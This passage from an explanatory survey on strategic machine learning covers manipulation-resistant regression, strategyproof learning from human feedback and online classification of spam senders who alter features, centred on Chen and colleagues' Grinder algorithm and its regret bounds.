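Equilibria can be much less accurate than this. When the model is a single number, the worst-case ratio of the squared error in equilibrium to the minimum squared error grows in proportion to the number of agents. When the model is a line, the ratio has no upper limit. Hossain and Shah's example has four agents at features 0, 0.5 − ε/2, 0.5 + ε/2 and 1, with labels that lie almost on a line. The two middle agents exaggerate in opposite directions, which tilts the line away from the agents at the ends. The ratio is 1 + 1/ε², or 101 for ε = 0.1.

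The ratio is high because least squares would have fitted the honest labels almost perfectly. With ε = 0.1, no prediction is off by more than about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. As ε shrinks, the ratio grows without limit while the errors shrink towards zero. The other ratios in this section need the same caution, since they all compare a rule's error with the minimum error and don't show how large that minimum is.

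In Hossain and Shah's experiments, the average case was milder than the worst case, and the ratio fell as the number of agents grew. Least absolute deviations did no worse than the equilibria of the manipulable rules they tested, even though they measured squared error, which least squares is designed to minimise. Hossain and Shah also showed that, under least squares, agents who start from honest reports and take turns choosing their best report may never reach an equilibrium.

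### Human feedback

Huang and colleagues suggest that the same concern arises whenever people have a stake in a model they help train. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of which outputs are better. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that one strategic rater can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. They also proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, measured by the raters' average benefit. Their own method takes a median of the raters' estimated preferences. Under extra assumptions it is approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

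## How can a classifier be learned when people alter their features to pass it?

The regression rules deal with misreported labels. In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues turn to altered features, with the spam filter as the running example. Each round of their model has four steps:

1. A sender has an email with d features, each between 0 and 1, and a label, which is +1 for a genuine email and −1 for spam.
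2. The learner, who has not seen the email, commits to a linear classifier.
3. The sender sees the classifier and may shift the email's features by a distance of at most δ, the manipulation radius.
4. The learner receives the altered features, learns the true label, and counts a mistake if the classifier got it wrong.

The model assumes no pattern in the emails, so its guarantees cover the worst possible sequence. Senders think only about the current round. In the paper's main example, a sender gains a fixed amount of utility from delivery and loses some for each unit they move the email's features. The sender's best response is to move the email just far enough to pass, or to leave it alone if that is too far. Genuine senders do this too, for example when a company rewords a newsletter that the filter would block.

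### Two kinds of regret

The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it made minus the number that the best single classifier would have made. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

External regret counts the other classifier's mistakes on the emails that actually arrived, which senders had altered to pass whatever classifier was in use. Stackelberg regret counts the mistakes that classifier would have made if senders had altered their emails to pass it instead.

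Chen and colleagues show how much these can differ with an example that has two features, two classifiers and δ = 0.1. Classifier h accepts an email if its features add up to at least 1. Classifier h′ accepts it if the second feature is at most 0.25 more than half the first.

| Email | True features | Share of emails | Under h | Under h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam A | (0.4, 0.5) | 5% | Passes after alteration | Passes after alteration |
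| Spam B | (0.6, 0.6) | 15% | Passes unaltered | Passes after alteration |
| Genuine C | (0.8, 0.9) | 5% | Passes unaltered | Fails, too far to move |
| Genuine D | (0.65, 0.3) | 75% | Passes after alteration | Passes unaltered |

When senders respond to the classifier in use, h misclassifies 20% of emails and h′ misclassifies 25%, so h is better. But h′ would misclassify only 5% of the emails sent in response to h. Spam A, for instance, moves to (0.45, 0.55), which passes h but not h′. In contrast, h would misclassify 90% of the emails sent in response to h′, because the senders of D had no reason to alter their emails, which fall just short of h's threshold.

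On average, each round with h therefore adds 0.15 to the external regret measured against h′, and each round with h′ adds 0.05 to the Stackelberg regret. Whether the learner always plays one or mixes the two, at least one regret grows linearly in the number of rounds T, because every round adds to one or the other (Theorem 3.3).

This can mislead a learner that tests new classifiers on old emails. Suppose it starts with classifier h. From its records, it estimates that another classifier, h′, would misclassify only 5% of emails, so it switches, and the error rate rises to 25%. From the new records, it estimates that h would misclassify 90%, so it stays with h′, even though h is better.

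The conflict disappears if every agent responds in the way that is worst for the learner. Chen and colleagues prove that Stackelberg regret is then never larger than external regret, so keeping external regret low also keeps Stackelberg regret low. (Their verbal summary states this implication backwards, but the inequality is right.) The example doesn't meet this condition, because the senders of D help the learner by altering their emails to pass h.

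Some standard methods also avoid the trap. EXP3, a common algorithm for choosing among options when only the chosen option's result is visible, scores each classifier by the mistakes it makes while in use. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, list a Stackelberg regret for unmodified EXP3 that grows roughly as √(T × N × ln N), where N is the number of classifiers. But EXP3 has to try every classifier, and there are infinitely many linear classifiers.

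### What an altered email reveals

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Grinder, learns about many classifiers from one email. The email that arrived is within δ of the true features, and so is whatever the sender would have sent to another classifier. The two versions are therefore within 2δ of each other. If the other classifier's boundary is more than 2δ from the email that arrived, that classifier would make the same decision on both versions. The learner has the true label, so it can check whether that decision would have been a mistake.

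Grinder uses a simpler and more cautious test, based on the score that a linear classifier gives an email, which must be zero or more for the email to pass. It treats the decision as known only if the score is at least 4√d·δ or at most −4√d·δ. Because the coefficients lie between −1 and 1, such an email is at least 2δ from the classifier's boundary. The paper presents the two conditions as equivalent, but an email can be at least 2δ from the boundary without its score reaching either cut-off. For example, if email C arrives unaltered, it is 0.224 from the boundary of h′, which is more than 2δ = 0.2, so h′ would certainly have rejected it. But its score of −0.25 is above the cut-off of −0.57, so Grinder treats the decision as unknown. Grinder therefore loses some information but makes no false inferences.

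The algorithm treats each classifier as a point whose coordinates are its coefficients. An email then defines two parallel planes in this space of classifiers. Beyond one plane are classifiers that would certainly have accepted it, beyond the other are those that would certainly have rejected it, and the band in between is uncertain. Grinder works as follows:

1. It starts with a single region that contains every classifier.
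2. In each round it picks a region at random, favouring those with more weight, and then picks a classifier uniformly from that region and uses it.
3. When the email arrives, it cuts every region along the two planes.
4. For each region outside the uncertain band, it works out whether the classifiers there would have made a mistake and updates their estimated loss.
5. It sets each region's weight to its volume multiplied by exp(−η × total estimated loss), where η controls how fast it learns.

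All the classifiers in a region have the same performance record, so one weight can represent infinitely many of them. When Grinder cuts a region, it gives each piece the region's record and a share of its weight proportional to the piece's volume. Grinder makes a small fraction of its picks based on volume alone, so that it keeps exploring regions that have done badly.

Grinder gets information about some classifiers more often than others. It corrects for this by dividing each loss by the probability of observing it. If that probability is ¼, a mistake counts as 4 when Grinder observes it and 0 otherwise, so it counts as 1 on average. But the probability depends on how senders would have responded to classifiers that the learner did not use. Chen and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies this probability. Their guarantee still holds if the oracle's relative error is at most 1/√T, where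 T is the number of rounds, or about 3% for 1,000 rounds.

### How good the guarantee is

Let V be the volume of the whole space of classifiers and v the volume of the smallest region after T rounds. Grinder's expected Stackelberg regret is at most a constant times

√(T × log(TV/v) × log(V/v)).

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for any learner, some sequence of emails causes a regret of at least

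√(T × log(V/u)) / (9√2),

where u is the smallest region that the emails' true features define. If V is a million times u, this is about 11 mistakes in 1,000 rounds.

The proof of the lower bound uses senders who never alter anything, although the learner doesn't know this. The same email keeps arriving, and its label is spam either slightly more or slightly less than half the time. A learner makes about √T extra mistakes before it can tell which. Then a new email arrives on which the classifiers that are still among the best disagree, and the learner faces the same problem again. Because these senders are honest, the bound measures how hard it is to learn a linear classifier, but not how much harder manipulation makes it.

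Chen and colleagues call the two bounds "nearly matching". One NeurIPS reviewer asked how v and u differ and whether the bounds really match, then raised the score after reading the authors' reply. The bounds are close only if v and u are similar. The two volumes can differ because u depends only on the emails, while v also depends on which classifiers Grinder used.

Another reviewer asked how the regret depends on δ. Neither formula contains δ, which affects them only through the sizes of the regions. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, point out that the bound can grow in proportion to T on the worst sequences. For example, if the smallest region halves in every round, log(V/v) is proportional to T, so the bound gives no guarantee.

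### Simulations

Chen and colleagues compared Grinder with EXP3 on synthetic data, because measuring Stackelberg regret requires the original features. Each simulation ran for 1,000 rounds and was repeated 30 times, with δ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3 or 0.5. The two features followed normal distributions with a spread of 0.3, centred on 0.7 for genuine emails and 0.4 for spam.

Grinder did better than EXP3 in every setting, including when senders wanted the highest possible score rather than just a pass. Its performance worsened as δ grew and when the classes overlapped more. When both algorithms chose from the same fixed set of classifiers, Grinder did best with an exact oracle, but it also did better than EXP3 when its oracle was an approximate one that used logistic regression on past rounds.

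One reviewer asked whether the results only showed the advantage of adapting the set of classifiers over using a fixed grid. Adapting the set may explain part of Grinder's advantage over EXP3 when Grinder could use any linear classifier and EXP3 could not. But Grinder also did better when both used the same fixed set, because it learned about several classifiers at once.

If 0.3 is the standard deviation and the classes are equally common, even the best line would misclassify about a quarter of the unaltered emails, although Chen and colleagues say that only a few points violate the margin between the classes. The simulations would then test Grinder on fairly noisy data, but they use only two features and senders who respond exactly as the model assumes.

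### Running time and substitute losses

Grinder must compute the volumes of many-sided regions, a #P-hard problem for which nobody knows an efficient exact method when there are many features. Even if another program supplied the volumes, the running time could grow as Tᵈ, where T is the number of rounds and d is the number of features. For 1,000 rounds and ten features, that is 10³⁰. Chen and colleagues therefore present Grinder as a result about how much can be learned, rather than as a practical algorithm.

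A reviewer asked why they hadn't used a convex substitute for the number of mistakes. Machine-learning methods often minimise such a substitute because a convex function has no low points other than its minimum, so small downhill steps lead there. One example is the hinge loss, which for a genuine email is 1 minus the score, or zero if the score is above 1.

Chen and colleagues reply with a counterexample that uses h, h′ and a genuine email at (0.55, 0.4). Under h the email scores −0.05, so the sender moves it to (0.61, 0.4), where the hinge loss is 0.99. The email passes h′ unaltered, with a loss of 0.875, and also passes the classifier halfway between h and h′ unaltered, with a loss of 0.9625. This is more than 0.9325, the average of the losses under h and h′, so the loss is not convex. The paper gives 0.95 for the halfway classifier because it rescales the coefficients, but the conclusion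 is the same. Chen and colleagues left finding a suitable convex loss as an open question.

Other models avoid the problem by changing the assumptions. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), Dong and co-authors keep the loss convex. As Podimata explains, agents in this model want the highest possible score rather than just a pass. Small changes to the classifier therefore don't cause sudden jumps in behaviour.

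Podimata writes that Grinder "trades efficiency for generality". The Strategic Perceptron, a 2021 algorithm, runs efficiently and makes a limited number of mistakes, but it is less general because it requires agents who respond rationally and a gap between the true features of the two classes.

Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025), in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, removed the need for perfect separation with an efficient algorithm that tolerates a small share of labels that contradict the best classifier. It requests labels only for some of the cases it rejects, where the features are true because a rational agent who can't pass has no reason to alter them. But they assume that true features are spread uniformly over a ball and that the learner knows the cost of manipulation.

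Balcan and Beyhaghi also say that the 2020 algorithm's performance "degrades arbitrarily with the level of noise". But the algorithm's regret bound has no term for noise, and it compares the learner with the best classifier even when no classifier is perfect. Noise may matter more for the oracle, which Chen and colleagues consider easiest to approximate when few points violate the margin.

### When the learner doesn't know δ

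The learner needs to know δ to use Grinder. If the learner sets δ too high, Grinder's inferences are still correct, but it makes fewer of them. If the learner sets δ too low, Grinder may credit classifiers with decisions that a sender could have changed. Podimata notes that the guarantee doesn't require rational agents, because it holds for any alteration within δ.

The Strategic Perceptron can cope with an unknown manipulation cost if there is a gap between the classes and agents respond rationally. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023), by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, handles an unknown cost when the learner has unaltered training data and must commit permanently to one classifier. Its method minimises the worst-case loss over a range of possible costs. According to Podimata, the paper shows that a learner that assumes a single cost may have no useful guarantee unless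 that cost is exactly right. The method uses a hinge loss modified to allow for agents' movements, but the extra term makes the loss non-convex for genuine cases, so it does not answer the 2020 question either.

Work since 2023 has also replaced the distance δ with a manipulation graph, which lists the feature vectors an agent can reach from each starting point. For example, a lender might list the credit-card changes open to an applicant. With a known graph and N possible classifiers, Hutton and colleagues achieve a Stackelberg regret proportional to √(T × log N) on every sequence. This bound avoids the dependence on tiny regions and, ignoring constants, is about a tenth of EXP3's for 100 classifiers.

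To get this rate, the learner must sometimes use a classifier from outside the original set. An earlier method, by Ahmadi and colleagues, occasionally accepts everyone for a round, which gives agents no reason to alter their features and lets the learner see the true ones. For a spam filter, this means letting all spam through during that round. Hutton and colleagues compare knowing the graph to knowing δ. They cite a 2023 result that when the learner doesn't know which manipulations are possible, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to N.

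### Should agents see the classifier?

A reviewer called the order of play "a bit artificial" and asked why agents should see the classifier before responding. Podimata agrees that real agents rarely know the whole classifier, and says the assumption comes from the game theory the field draws on.

However, hiding the classifier can lead the learner to make more mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied agents who see only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them. If each classifier counts 90% as much as the one after it, the learner can make on the order of ten times as many mistakes as when it reveals the current one. This result applies to learners that don't randomise, and assumes that some classifier would make no mistakes.

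The same reviewer asked why the learner couldn't commit to a probability distribution over classifiers. Ahmadi and colleagues found that every learner's regret grows in proportion to T in the worst case if agents respond to the probabilities before the draw, but can grow more slowly if agents see which classifier was drawn. Grinder already draws its classifier at random and shows agents the result.

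### Gaming, improvement and cost

The 2020 model treats every alteration as gaming, which suits spam filtering better than college admissions. Podimata distinguishes features that affect the true outcome from those that are only correlated with it. Paying off debt makes a borrower more likely to repay, while opening extra credit cards may only raise the credit score. A learner who wants to reward only changes that improve the true outcome has to find out which features cause it.

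*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) allows agents' labels to change when their features do. It assumes that an agent who moves to new features becomes as likely to succeed as agents who had those features originally. It also assumes that raising a feature never lowers this chance, that each feature has a fixed cost per unit of improvement, and that the learner has training data that agents have not altered.

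Suppose a college would set a pass mark of 60 if applicants didn't respond to it, and every applicant is willing to raise their score by up to 10 points to pass. If the added points are all gaming, the best pass mark is 70. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that when the added points bring real improvement of this kind, the best mark is between 60 and 70. Their main assumption fails for spam, because a reworded spam email is still spam even if its features match those of a genuine email.

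Stackelberg regret also does not account for the effort agents put into passing the classifier. In the four-email example, h does better by this measure, even though the genuine senders of D, who account for 75% of all emails, must alter their messages to have them delivered under h but not under h′. Podimata reviews research that measures this "social burden" and finds that making a classifier more robust to manipulation can increase the burden on qualified people, with disadvantaged groups bearing a disproportionate share.
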